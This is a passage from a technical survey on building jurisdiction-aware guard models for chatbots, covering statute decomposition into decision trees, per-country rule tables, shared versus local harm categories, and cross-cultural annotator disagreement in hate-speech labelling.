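5. Does it concern a topic of public interest?
6. Does it go beyond plausible criticism, mainly to offend?

*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) compared four ways of giving this law to four open models. The average macro-F1, which is the mean of the F1 for criminal posts and the F1 for all others, was 0.53 when the prompt named the sections, 0.57 when it described the offences, 0.56 when it contained all six steps, and 0.59 when each step had its own prompt. Separate prompts were best for three models, but the strongest model, Gemma-4 26B, did better with all the steps in one prompt.

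OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved from 0.44 with only the section titles to 0.72 with separate steps. The second run also gave the model eight labelled examples for each step, so the improvement can't be attributed to the separate steps alone. Even in their best set-ups, the four open models missed between 26% and 57% of the criminally relevant posts. Gnadt and colleagues recommend using such systems to sort posts before human review, not to decide alone.

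Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, describe the winning system, which didn't use the steps. They trained several language models on the final labels and combined the votes of nine versions. The system reached a macro-F1 of 0.83 on the hidden test set, compared with 0.74 for the best entry from Gnadt and colleagues. Every model they tried did better with training than with prompting. A team with thousands of labels for one country's offence may therefore do better without a tree. But the labels are specific to that offence, and Steigerwald and colleagues warn that their system will not transfer to another legal framework without renewed validation.

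Splitting definitions into sub-questions worked less well in a study of English hate speech. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, split the definitions behind several research datasets into questions and tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. On three of the datasets, splitting significantly improved the result in six of 30 comparisons and worsened it in 11. On a fourth, it never helped. GPT-6 Sol did not improve significantly on any dataset, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.72 on one.

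These results can be reconciled with von Cossel's. Five of the six improvements came mainly from fewer false alarms, and the German tree also reduced false alarms. A plausible explanation is that sub-questions help when a model flags far more than the rule covers. German criminal law covers much less than most people would call hate speech, so a model that relies on a general sense of offensiveness raises many false alarms that sub-questions can remove. The research datasets use broader definitions, which leaves less to correct. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same posts to the same models under both a broad definition and a statute.

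The newer models are still better at identifying the group a text refers to than at classifying its conduct, such as threats, dehumanisation or milder hostility. In the English study, all six models designed to choose between fixed answers had a macro-F1 above 0.92 for the group, but none got above 0.54 for conduct. Some conduct categories were rare, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but the German studies found much the same pattern. A builder should therefore devote most of the legal notes and examples to conduct.

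### What a private chat leaves out

A decision tree for public posts can skip legal elements that every such post meets. Zufall and colleagues didn't ask whether a post was public, because they were labeling public social media posts. Someone who uses their labels to train a guard for a private chatbot keeps that assumption without noticing, and the guard will treat a user's diary entry as public speech.

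Like most of the Rabat factors, several other elements depend on facts outside the text. A builder can replace some of them with information about the product and others with a narrower question about the text:

| Element | Why the chat doesn't settle it | What a builder can use |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A novelist, a moderator and a propagandist may send the same request | Whether the text urges hatred or only quotes, reports or depicts it; the purpose the user gives |
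| Publicity | Only one person reads the answer | Whether the app publishes its output; whether the user asks for a leaflet, post or speech |
| Audience | The chat rarely identifies later readers | The operator's facts about age limits, country and type of user |
| Likelihood of harm | It depends on current events and on who spreads the text | A temporary setting for riots or election violence, which local staff turn on and off |
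| Truth of a factual claim | It needs evidence | A short list of facts that courts treat as established; otherwise human review |

None of these substitutes is as good as the element it replaces. Users can lie about their purpose, for example by saying that a request is for a novel. Asking directly about intent can also make a model miss hateful texts. When Paschalides and colleagues added such a question for a small model called Laya, its recall on one dataset fell from 0.55 to 0.28, mostly because it classified hateful texts as unintentional. Asking about the wording is probably safer. The lay annotators did much the same, since they had to use the post itself to judge whether it showed the intent that German law requires.

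The tree also needs a third answer, "unknown", for elements nobody has supplied information about. When some answers are unknown, a single "no" still makes an AND false, and a single "yes" still makes an OR true. Otherwise, the result is unknown.

Post A calls all members of a religion criminals who should be expelled. Its target is a religious group, and a model following German case law will probably answer yes to incitement. The third question, whether the text could disturb the public peace, depends on what happens to the text, so the answer for a private chat is unknown without more context. If the operator says the app posts its output to a public page, the answer is probably yes. If the chat is a private history lesson, the answer is almost certainly no, because a text that one student reads can hardly disturb the peace.

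The right default for an undecided case depends on how the system uses the result. The GermEval task allowed only two labels, so Gnadt and colleagues treated undecided cases as not punishable, following the principle that doubt favours the accused. Zufall and colleagues did the same with irony. This is a good rule for a guard that blocks answers automatically. Gnadt and colleagues note that a system that sends posts to human reviewers could reasonably do the opposite, since a false alarm then takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

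A builder should also avoid label names that call a text punishable, because a guard that has seen only a chat can't establish that. It can establish at most that the text would meet the conditions of section 130(1) if someone published it with the required intent. Logs and refusal messages should use that or similar wording, because telling a user that they have committed a crime would usually be false.

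### Tests that judges made

Von Cossel expects the method to transfer to other civil law countries, because their lawyers apply codes in the same step-by-step way. The paper tests only one provision of one code, so this is still a reasonable guess. The method may also work for American speech law, which looks like a harder case because its tests come from court decisions. *Legal Rule Induction* (2025) explains that a precedent also produces a rule, its holding, which later courts apply to new facts. The German tree already depends on court decisions for the meaning of "incites hatred".

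Researchers have split several American rules in this way. One lets a federal court hear a dispute under state law if no plaintiff is a citizen of the same state as any defendant and the claim exceeds $75,000. *Chain of Logic* (2024) reports that breaking such rules into elements worked better than other ways of prompting. *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025) turns the rule against hearsay into three questions: is there a statement, did someone make it outside court, and does a party offer it to prove what it asserts?

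The third question matters most, as two examples in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) show. A witness's report that Susan said Tom was in town is hearsay if it is offered to prove that Tom was in town. Evidence that Arthur, speaking English, accused Mary of robbery is not hearsay if it is offered to prove that he knew English, because it doesn't matter whether the accusation was true. These are good signs for the method, but such exercises come with complete facts, which speech cases rarely do.

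The *Brandenburg* test for incitement is easy to write as a formula: the speaker advocates force or lawbreaking AND intends to produce it AND the lawbreaking is imminent AND the speech is likely to produce it. Post B, about dealing with a group by force one day, is not incitement under this test because it fails on imminence. A text that tells a crowd to burn down a building tonight meets the advocacy and imminence conditions, but a guard can't determine the speaker's intent or the likelihood of a fire from the wording alone. A guard using the American tree can therefore clear many texts but confirm very few violations.

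The *Miller* test for obscenity also requires all three of its conditions to be met, and the state law's definition of sexual conduct gives the builder a list to work from. But a model's answers about community standards and serious value would be predictions of what a jury would decide. For post D, the explicit story about consenting adults, a builder can get a reliable yes on whether it is explicit, but few other reliable answers.

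Case law also changes in ways that a new legal note can't handle. After the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Counterman* in 2023, a builder with a tree for Colorado's law on threats would have had to add a condition about the speaker's recklessness. German courts can also narrow an offence, so the two systems differ in degree, and both require someone to keep reading the judgments.

The method fits worst where judges weigh factors against each other, as the European Court of Human Rights does, because a strong factor can then make up for a weak one, and AND and OR can't express that. A builder could give each factor a weight and add them up, but no court has published weights, so the builder would have to choose them. The GermEval scheme has the same problem on a smaller scale. When its steps on public interest and abusive criticism conflict, a judge decides the outcome by freely weighing the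 circumstances, and the scheme omits that step by design.

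## Separating shared categories from local ones

A builder can arrange a harm taxonomy for several countries' laws in four ways. They can use one global list, apply the strictest rule everywhere, keep a separate list for each country, or record facts about each text and use a table of local rules to derive the verdicts from them. Recording facts takes the most work to set up, but it can give each country its own verdict without relabelling the texts.

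### Four ways to arrange a taxonomy

A global list of categories makes guard models comparable. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier with seven categories derived from AILuminate's 12 hazards, and argues that verdicts from an ad hoc list are neither comparable across systems nor citable. Comparability helps researchers, but it doesn't make a verdict right in any particular country. It is also easy to lose, because developers can alter the list. This classifier's developers merged some hazards and added two categories that the standard lacks, so anyone comparing their model with another has to match up the categories first.

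Under the strictest-rule design, the guard blocks a text everywhere if any of the countries bans it. The operator doesn't need to know where users are and rarely breaks a speech law. But adding a country can only reduce what users in the other countries may read. A most-permissive design instead blocks a text only if all the countries ban it.

Separate lists can follow each law closely, but they are hard to keep consistent. Zhao and colleagues extracted one list for each language setting in BabelSafe and got six categories for Turkey and 19 for Brazil. Much of the difference comes from the amount each government has written about AI. But the Italian list has 13 categories and the Spanish list has nine, even though both come from the EU AI Act alone. A guard model could therefore score differently for Italy and Spain under the same law.

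Separate lists also require more labels. With eight countries, 10,000 training examples need 80,000 labels, and a ninth country adds another 10,000. A fact record with five fields needs 50,000 answers for the same examples, and adding a ninth country requires only new rules, provided its law depends on facts that annotators have already recorded. *HaloGuard 1.0* mentions a similar benefit of its fine-grained labels, which deployers can map onto their own rules.

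### Recording the facts once

A good template for the record comes from Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, whose team included a scholar of criminal law. They divide a definition of hate speech into five choices:

1. Which groups count as targets.
2. Whether a society's dominant group can be a target.
3. Whether it matters who is speaking.
4. How the text refers to the group: by a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur.
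5. Which possible consequences count, from incitement to violence down to insult.

Some settings, such as incitement to hatred or violence, are standard because most definitions and laws include them. Others are optional, such as protection for groups defined by language, which a system for Belgian law would include and one for Dutch law would not.

Khurana and colleagues expect a team to choose its settings before annotation starts. With a fact record, the team can postpone many of those choices. The annotator notes that a post attacks people for their language, and the Belgian and Dutch rules then treat that fact differently. Existing datasets rarely support this approach. Of the 20 English datasets that Khurana and colleagues reviewed, none takes the speaker into account, and 15 don't specify whether dominant groups count as targets, which was the question that decided the German "potatoes"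 case.

Their criteria cover only hate speech, so a record for incitement and obscenity needs more fields. The record below has five fields and assumes that an unpaid adult posted each specimen on a public web page without age checks during a calm period.

| Field | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target group | Members of a religion | A group | Jews, by implication | None | None; the target is a religion's founder |
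| Conduct | Calls them criminals, demands expulsion | Says force will be needed | Denies the Holocaust | Tells a sexual story | Ridicules a revered figure |
| Explicitness | No violence or sex | Force, but no act or date | No violence or sex | Explicit sex | No violence or sex |
| Consent | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Invented adults who consent | Not relevant |
| Further context | Religion unknown | Group unknown | None needed | Written to arouse, no claim to be art | Purpose unknown |

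The rule table then lists the facts that make a text unlawful in each country. These rules heavily simplify the statutes by treating "probably an offence" as "yes" and leaving out offences that prosecutors rarely use against such texts, such as reviling a religion in Germany and obscene writing in Japan.

| Conduct | Further fact required | Unlawful in |
|---|---|---|
| Degrades a group or says force is needed against it | The group is religious | Germany, India, Singapore, Indonesia |
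| The same | The group is racial or ethnic | The same four, plus England and Wales, China |
| Denies the Holocaust | The text is public | Germany |
| The same | A court would find it grossly offensive | England and Wales |
| Describes sex explicitly | The site has no age check | Germany |
| The same | The text has no artistic value | Indonesia, China |
| The same | A judge would find it obscene | India, Singapore |
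| Mocks a religion's founder | The author acts from malice or means to wound | India, Singapore |
| The same | The text expresses hatred or hostility | Indonesia |
| The same | The religion stands for an ethnic group | China |

If the record lacks a fact that a rule depends on, the verdict is left undecided. Post A degrades members of a religion, so it is unlawful in four countries. The verdict is undecided in England and Wales and in China, where it depends on which religion the post targets.

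| Country | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Germany | Unlawful | Open | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
| England and Wales | Open | Open | Open | Lawful | Lawful |
| India | Unlawful | Open | Lawful | Open | Open |
| Japan | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Singapore | Unlawful | Open | Lawful | Open | Open |
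| Indonesia | Unlawful | Open | Lawful | Unlawful | Open |
| China | Open | Open | Lawful | Unlawful | Open |

One new fact can settle several verdicts. If it turns out that post B is about a religious group, its column becomes identical to post A's, and four open verdicts change to unlawful without any relabelling. (In Germany, post B would then fall under section 130, even if section 111 doesn't apply.)

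### What the simpler designs get wrong

The strictest-rule design blocks all five posts, because A, C and D are unlawful somewhere and B and E may be. The most-permissive design follows American law here and passes all five. Their errors can be read off the grid:

| Country | Lawful posts that the strictest rule blocks | Unlawful posts that the most permissive rule passes | Open verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
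| United States | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Germany | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| England and Wales | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Japan | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Indonesia | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 15 |

Each open verdict will add an error to one design or the other once somebody supplies the missing fact. The strictest rule therefore wrongly blocks between 17 and 32 of the 40 combinations of post and country, and the most permissive rule wrongly passes between 8 and 23. The five posts are all close to a legal boundary, so both designs would do much better on ordinary traffic. The grid also can't show that the fact record is accurate, because the grid's verdicts come from the rule table.

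A similar approach did badly in a real test. Fillies, Mitsikas and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Context-Aware NLP Moderation for Child Safety*, built a system for children's chat rooms. One language model tags each message from a fixed list of harms. Two others find the laws of the user's region and rewrite them as rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. A rule can require two tags at once. In California, for example, an extremist symbol is unlawful only when combined with a symbolic threat.

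Fillies and colleagues tested the system on 24 posts punishable under the EU's minimum standard, 134 toxic but lawful posts, and 134 harmless chat messages. The system found all 24 punishable posts, but only 14% of the posts it flagged were punishable. The reported scores imply that it classified every toxic but lawful post as illegal, along with about ten harmless messages. For EU hate speech law, it was no better than a plain toxicity detector. The team defends some over-flagging as appropriate for children, which is fair, but a system that cites a statute to the user should apply it correctly.

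The tags probably explain much of the failure. They record that a message concerns religion or ethnicity, but no tag covers incitement to hatred, so the rules can't distinguish incitement from insult. Some of the rules are also doubtful. One cites a federal statute on criminal conspiracy, which means an agreement to commit a crime, for a tag that seems to be about conspiracy theories. A builder should have lawyers write the rule table, and should check that the record contains every fact the rules need. The conduct field needs the most care because language models are weakest there.

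### Earlier searches for common ground

Some categories don't need a separate rule for each country. They matter most to an operator that doesn't know where its users are.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* was an early attempt to put governments and companies into one taxonomy. It drew 314 risk categories from eight EU, US and Chinese government policies and 16 company policies, all read manually because of concern that a language model would invent things. It also lists the risks that all three governments mention, giving their number as seven but naming ten, including privacy violations and discriminatory activities. None of the ten is hate speech, incitement or sexual content. The three governments may still have common ground on speech, because the sources were mostly AI policies rather than criminal codes, and the American one was an executive order that the next president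 revoked.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* also warns that policies can agree on a broad category but differ on its details. For example, every company it covers prohibits harassment, but none names more than six of the taxonomy's 11 forms of harassment in its policy. Under "celebrating suffering", the French company Mistral bans denial of events such as the Holocaust, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu ban beautifying wars of aggression.

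Later projects made the lists longer. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turned the taxonomy into a safety benchmark. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to extract over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from more than 150 policies, and BabelSafe applied a similar method to each jurisdiction. GUARDSET-X sorts its rules by field, such as finance or social media, and BabelSafe sorts them by language, but neither identifies which rules the countries share.

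For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), native speakers wrote 7,419 harmful prompts in eight languages and marked each as harmful everywhere or only in specific cultures. They marked 34% as local overall, with shares ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. These figures are rough because, according to the study's instructions, many annotators had answered the global-or-local question incorrectly.

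The "local" label also covers both rules that vary by country and harms that take local knowledge to recognise. Under the instructions, a question about consuming marijuana is local because many countries allow it. But annotators also marked as local a request for help threatening Dalits, members of India's most oppressed castes, into leaving a school. Threatening pupils is wrong everywhere, and only the knowledge needed to recognise the target is local. A guard model needs local rules for the marijuana question and local training examples for the threat.

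Local and global categories may still belong in the same training set. Aakanksha and colleagues found that a chatbot trained only on local harms gave 78% fewer harmful answers to global prompts and 71% fewer to local ones. Training on both kinds of harm gave reductions of 64% and 60%. But with a simpler training method, local-only training had a smaller advantage on global prompts and did worse than mixed training on local ones. The results are therefore weak evidence for training on local harms alone, and better evidence that the two kinds of training help each other. The experiment didn't measure how often the chatbots refused requests that are lawful in the user's country.

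Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since applied the distinction to whole categories in *XL-SafetyBench*, a benchmark with 25 subcategories shared by ten countries and another 25 for each country. "Shared" here means only that the label is the same. Racial hate speech is on the shared list, although US law protects most of it. The local lists have exactly five entries per theme, so they omit some relevant harms. Holocaust denial, for example, appears among Germany's criminal activities but not among those of France, which also punishes it. The same English label can also cover different harms. "Migrant worker abuse" is on the local lists of both South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but Choi and colleagues explain that the two entries concern different work permit systems and mostly different workers.

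### A test for shared categories

A better test compares the rules themselves. The builder writes out each country's elements for a proposed category and asks three questions:

1. **Same conduct.** Do the laws forbid the same act?
2. **Same victim.** Do they protect the same people?
3. **Same threshold.** Do they require the same seriousness, state of mind and likelihood of harm?

If any answer is no, the builder narrows the category and asks the questions again. The part that passes becomes a shared category, and the rest becomes local. A difference in threshold is tolerable if it concerns something the guard can't determine from the text.

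| Proposed category | Same conduct | Same victim | Same threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Yes | Only if the child is real | Close enough | Shared for real children, local for invented ones |
| Threats | Only threats of violence | Yes, if the target is identifiable | State of mind differs | Shared for serious threats of violence against identifiable people |
| Incitement to imminent violence | Yes | Yes | No, but the American test is usually the hardest to meet | Shared, with a gap in Japan |

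The laws on sexual images of children differ only over images of children who don't exist. A guard model often can't distinguish these from images of real children when they are realistic, so it should treat all realistic images as part of the shared category, even though this will block some that US law protects. The law on drawings varies by jurisdiction, so they belong in a local category, but a company may still ban them everywhere. For example, a social media rule in the dataset of Kang and colleagues covers "fictional or AI-generated depictions".

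The shared category for threats has to be narrower than the laws of India and Japan, which also punish threats to someone's reputation or property. Legal systems would still differ in the state of mind they require of the speaker, which a guard model can't reliably determine from one message.

Incitement is the hardest of the three categories. A call to violence that meets the *Brandenburg* test will be punishable almost anywhere. In Japan, however, if the speaker has no political purpose, incitement to murder or arson is punishable only if someone then commits the crime. A builder still loses very little by blocking such calls in Japan, since nobody has a good reason to want a chatbot that urges a crowd to attack someone immediately.

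None of the five specimen posts falls into these shared categories, so an operator that doesn't know its users' locations and applies only the shared rules would allow all five, as the most-permissive design does.

### Choosing the facts is a judgment too

A fact record isn't neutral, because somebody decides which facts matter. A field for the target group requires annotators to choose whether Jews, Sikhs or Uyghurs are a religious or an ethnic group, and the verdict can depend on that choice. An annotator who writes "denies the Holocaust" also takes a position on history, though a correct one. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on a guard model with Russian category labels, is unusually explicit about this. It describes its taxonomy as one deployment policy, "not a claim about what constitutes harm in general", and calls its categories for politics and religion normative.

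The taxonomies that Egal and Taskin audited had no category for a child's report of being hurt. A fact record would also miss such a report if it had no field for who is hurting whom.

The builder can reduce the damage by asking annotators separate questions about religion and ethnicity, so that they can say yes to both. The builder can also ask people in each country what the record leaves out, and keep the original texts so that later annotators can add a field. A global list requires the same choices about which facts matter, and it also fixes the verdict for every country.

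But adding every field that any government wants would be a mistake. Once a record notes whether a text insults the head of state, enforcing Turkey's law on insulting the president takes one more line in the rule table, as does enforcing a similar law elsewhere. A builder who has rejected such a law on human rights grounds should leave out any field that only this law needs. That is a political choice, and the builder should publish it with the list of fields.

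## Labelling examples when annotators and countries disagree

A team with a fact record and a rule table still needs people to read thousands of texts and fill in the record for each one. Guard models learn from these labels, and benchmarks use them as the correct answers. But careful people often label the same text differently, so the team has to decide who should label the texts and what to do when the labels conflict.

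### One hundred tweets under three laws

Korre and colleagues carried out the most direct test of legal labelling across countries, comparing Greek, Italian and UK law. Their annotators were a doctoral student in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and someone with a master's degree in European law. Each decided whether each of 100 hateful English tweets was prosecutable under each country's law. This took about ten hours, three to study the laws and seven to judge the tweets, some of which required research into slang and hashtags.

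| Law | Average kappa | Three votes for "prosecutable" | Two votes | One vote | No votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.19 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Italy | 0.42 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 |
| UK | 0.43 | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 |

Korre and colleagues converted the votes into a four-step scale rather than a majority label. The steps are prosecutable, likely prosecutable, unlikely prosecutable and not prosecutable. Although these names suggest odds of prosecution, adjacent steps differ by only one person's vote, so replacing one annotator could move many tweets up or down.

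The number of tweets labelled prosecutable also depends heavily on the rule for combining votes. Under Greek law, four tweets count as prosecutable if all three annotators must agree, 20 if a majority is enough, and 52 if a single vote is enough. The totals vary less by country. By majority vote, 25 tweets are prosecutable in Italy and 19 in the UK, though these are not necessarily the same tweets.

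Greek law may have produced the lowest agreement because it requires the speech to endanger both public order and its targets. The annotators found it hard to tell from the tweet alone whether it could incite violence. Higher agreement is possible, since the legal experts in the German study by Zufall and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.79, but they were judging invented posts under one country's law.

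Annotators disagreed about the tweet "Deport them all!" because the only one who considered it prosecutable took into account its timing and the American political climate. Korre and colleagues don't consider either reading wrong, and conclude that guidelines should specify whether annotators may use background information. If the labels are for a guard model, annotators should also record which background facts affected their decision, because the model may not have them.

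Some votes may be mistakes. Korre and colleagues suggest that tweets about women might be punishable in Greece, but the Greek statute they reprint lists sexual orientation and gender identity, not sex. Keeping every vote preserves errors like this along with reasonable disagreements.

### Eleven definitions and one label

*Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) used eleven definitions of hate speech from Canada's Criminal Code, the human rights codes of four Canadian provinces and territories, and the policies of five social media platforms. Ten law students judged 488 posts. At least three students judged each post, they could answer "unclear", and the majority vote decided the label. Only 22 posts (4.5%) violated any of the definitions, and another 28 were unclear.

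The law students often disagreed with the posts' existing labels. Two of the source datasets supplied 30 posts, of which earlier annotators had classed 16 as hate speech. The students found no violations among them. For example, one comment asked how anyone could lend money to a person who might be deported. Luo and colleagues regard this comment as discrimination but not hate speech.

A post counts as a violation if it breaks any one of the eleven definitions. This is the strictest-rule design again, so a "violation" can be a crime or just a breach of one platform's terms. Because the students also marked which definitions each post broke, another team could separate the labels by source.

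Violations were so rare that the students also rewrote harmless posts to make them violate a definition, for example by replacing an insult such as "jerk" with a slur. These edits and some extra posts from an existing dataset brought the total to 165 violations among 704 posts. Rewriting posts produces examples with little work, but it could easily teach a model to flag slurs and ignore everything else.

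### The same text in several countries

Studies that ask ordinary people in different countries to label the same text are much larger. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) recruited 1,061 people in Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the UK and the US to build the CREHate dataset. They labelled 1,580 English posts as hate or not. Each post received five votes in each country, and the majority vote became that country's label. All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between two countries averaged 78.8%, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the UK.

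These figures make national differences look bigger than they are. Lee and colleagues also drew pairs of random five-vote panels from all the countries combined. Two of these random panels disagreed on about 19% of posts, compared with 21% for two national panels. The gap between Singapore and South Africa is clearly larger than chance, but much of the disagreement is between individuals.

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) found a larger effect in *Multi3Hate*. They translated 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had 445 people in the US, Germany, Mexico, India and China label them. All five countries agreed on 44% of the memes. Average agreement between two countries was 74%, compared with 79% for random panels, and the US and India agreed on only 67%. For memes about transgender people, the US and China agreed on 42%, below the 50% expected from coin tosses,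 but this figure is rough because the category used only three images.

The D3CODE dataset covers more countries but has fewer ratings for each. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were. They grouped the countries into eight regions and collected at least three ratings per region for each comment. On some comments the regions split four against four. One comment, which blamed feminism for transgender athletes, was offensive to raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries, but not to those in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian and Chinese cultural spheres. A contrast between the West and everyone else doesn't explain this split. With so few ratings, one person can change a region's label, so some of these splits are probably due to chance.

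The DICES dataset has far more ratings per item, with 60 to 70 for each of its 990 chatbot conversations. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected these safety ratings from 173 people in the US and India. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same conversations, used 40 raters for each and found that around a quarter split the raters almost evenly. A normal panel can easily miss such a split, because three randomly chosen raters will be unanimous a quarter of the time even when opinion is evenly divided.

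Some of the disagreement is noise. Nineteen people in the earlier analysis rated conversations twice, four months apart, and 11 of them contradicted their own answers at least ten times. A team should therefore repeat some items for each annotator before attributing a difference to culture.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed eight datasets, including CREHate, D3CODE and DICES. They grouped countries into cultural zones based on a worldwide survey of values. Including the zone significantly improved predictions of the ratings in six of the eight datasets, but not in CREHate. On average, the zone accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters, but culture seems to matter a great deal for a few texts. Ignoring it would give roughly 10% of the items the label "safe", although people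 with one set of cultural values considered them unsafe.

### Four sources of disagreement

Disagreements between annotators need different remedies depending on their cause. The annotators' countries may have different laws, they may read the same law differently, one may know something the other doesn't, or they may have different values.

| Source | Example | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
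| Different law | Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and lawful in the US | Annotators agree about the text, and each law is clear | A label for each jurisdiction |
| Different reading of one law | Whether a call for deportation incites hatred | Annotators agree on the facts but not on an element of the offence | Expert adjudication |
| Different knowledge | Whether a word is a slur | The label changes once someone explains the reference | Local annotators |
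| Different values | Whether a joke about transgender people is hateful | The disagreement survives the explanation, and no law settles it | Stored label distributions |

One text can involve several of these. Labelling the deportation tweet required knowledge of American politics and also raised the legal question of whether that context counts.

Having lawyers write all the labels for each jurisdiction is expensive. Korre's annotators spent about 1.4 minutes on each judgment. At that speed, three experts each labelling 10,000 examples for eight countries would need about 5,600 hours in total. It is much cheaper to have lawyers write the rule table, let other annotators record the facts, and send the lawyers only the texts where an element is disputed.

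An adjudicator should give a reason as well as a verdict, and the team should add the reason to its guidelines so that later annotators don't repeat the argument. The choice of expert matters too. A second part of DICES compares the labels of Google's in-house safety experts with the majority view of a diverse American crowd. The two labels differed on 34% of 350 conversations, and in most of these only the expert considered the conversation unsafe. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so they are a good authority on company policy, but that doesn't qualify them to settle a question of German law.

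Disagreements caused by gaps in knowledge are the easiest to fix. One meme in Bui's dataset mentions New Year in Cologne, and only the German annotators labelled it as hate speech. The meme alludes to the mass sexual assaults there on New Year's Eve 2015, which started a national argument about refugees. In CREHate, the Australian panel labelled a post containing a slur for Aboriginal people as hate, but the American and Singaporean panels did not.

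An "I don't understand" button won't reliably reveal gaps in annotators' understanding. In D3CODE, annotators in North America, Western Europe and Oceania used it for about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural sphere, although all the comments were in English. Annotators from outside the English-speaking world may have been less willing to admit confusion. Asking annotators to explain a reference in their own words is slower but much more informative.

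Annotators can also differ within a country. In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of hate speech tests for Southeast Asian languages, annotators from Jakarta and Surabaya disagreed about which words sounded too formal. *GENDIS* (2026), which covers comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, warns that its small local panels can't fully represent their countries. A local panel may also leave out the people a text attacks. One post in CREHate calls the attitude of Malays sickening. The Australian and British panels labelled it as hate, but the Singaporean panel did not. The Singaporeans may have understood the remark better, but Malays are a minority in Singapore, so the panel may also have had few Malay members.

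Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, recommend recruiting annotators from the communities that hateful posts target. They add that this work exposes annotators to abuse aimed at their own group, so it requires proper pay, clear warnings and mental health support.

Unlike the other three sources of disagreement, differences in values may have no correct answer. Values also shouldn't decide a legal label. A post isn't incitement to hatred just because every annotator in Berlin finds it disgusting, and Davani and colleagues warn against using their ratings to set platform policy. Obscenity is a partial exception because the *Miller* test depends on community standards. The votes of local adults are therefore some evidence of what an American jury would decide about post D, the explicit story. They are weaker evidence in Japan, where judges decide what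 society accepts.

### How a majority erases a country

Suppose a team asks five people in each of four countries whether two of the specimen posts are hateful. Post B says a group will one day have to be dealt with by force, and post E mocks a religion's founder. The votes below are invented.

| Annotators | Post B: votes for "hateful" | Post E: votes for "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
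| Germany | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| England | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| India | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Majority label | Not hateful | Not hateful |

All five Indian annotators consider post E hateful, but the majority label is "not hateful". Giving each country one vote produces the same label, because India loses by three to one. Storing the overall share of "hateful" votes doesn't help either, since it is 35% for both posts. The team can distinguish mild disagreement in every country from a unanimous view in India only if it stores the votes by country.

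Real panels are often less balanced than this. In one dataset that Saakyan and colleagues examined, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural zone. They also searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that reported both the demographics and the geographic background of their raters, so most teams couldn't check their data for this imbalance.

Some benchmarks exclude items on which annotators disagree. For XL-SafetyBench, Choi and colleagues had two annotators per country check every item and discarded any that either considered invalid. This gives a cleaner test, but it may leave out the contested texts on which a guard model is most likely to fail.

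*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 6,448 prompts written in six Asia-Pacific countries, has a better design. Three native raters judge each answer in a sample. The benchmark takes the majority only within a country and keeps the individual votes. The raters judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately, so a breach of etiquette doesn't end up in the same category as a crime. Advice to give someone a clock, for example, is safe, but it is inappropriate in Chinese culture because the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral.

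Stored votes have limits as training data. Muhumuza and colleagues used HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and disagreed on almost half of the training posts. A model trained on majority labels correctly classified 80% of posts when the annotators agreed and 58% when they didn't. Training on the share of votes each label received barely changed either figure. But this is weak evidence against storing votes, because the models were scored against a single label per post and so got no credit for predicting a minority view. The model trained on vote shares was also less confident when it made mistakes on the border between hateful and offensive posts, which would help an operator decide what to send to a human reviewer.

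### Language models as annotators

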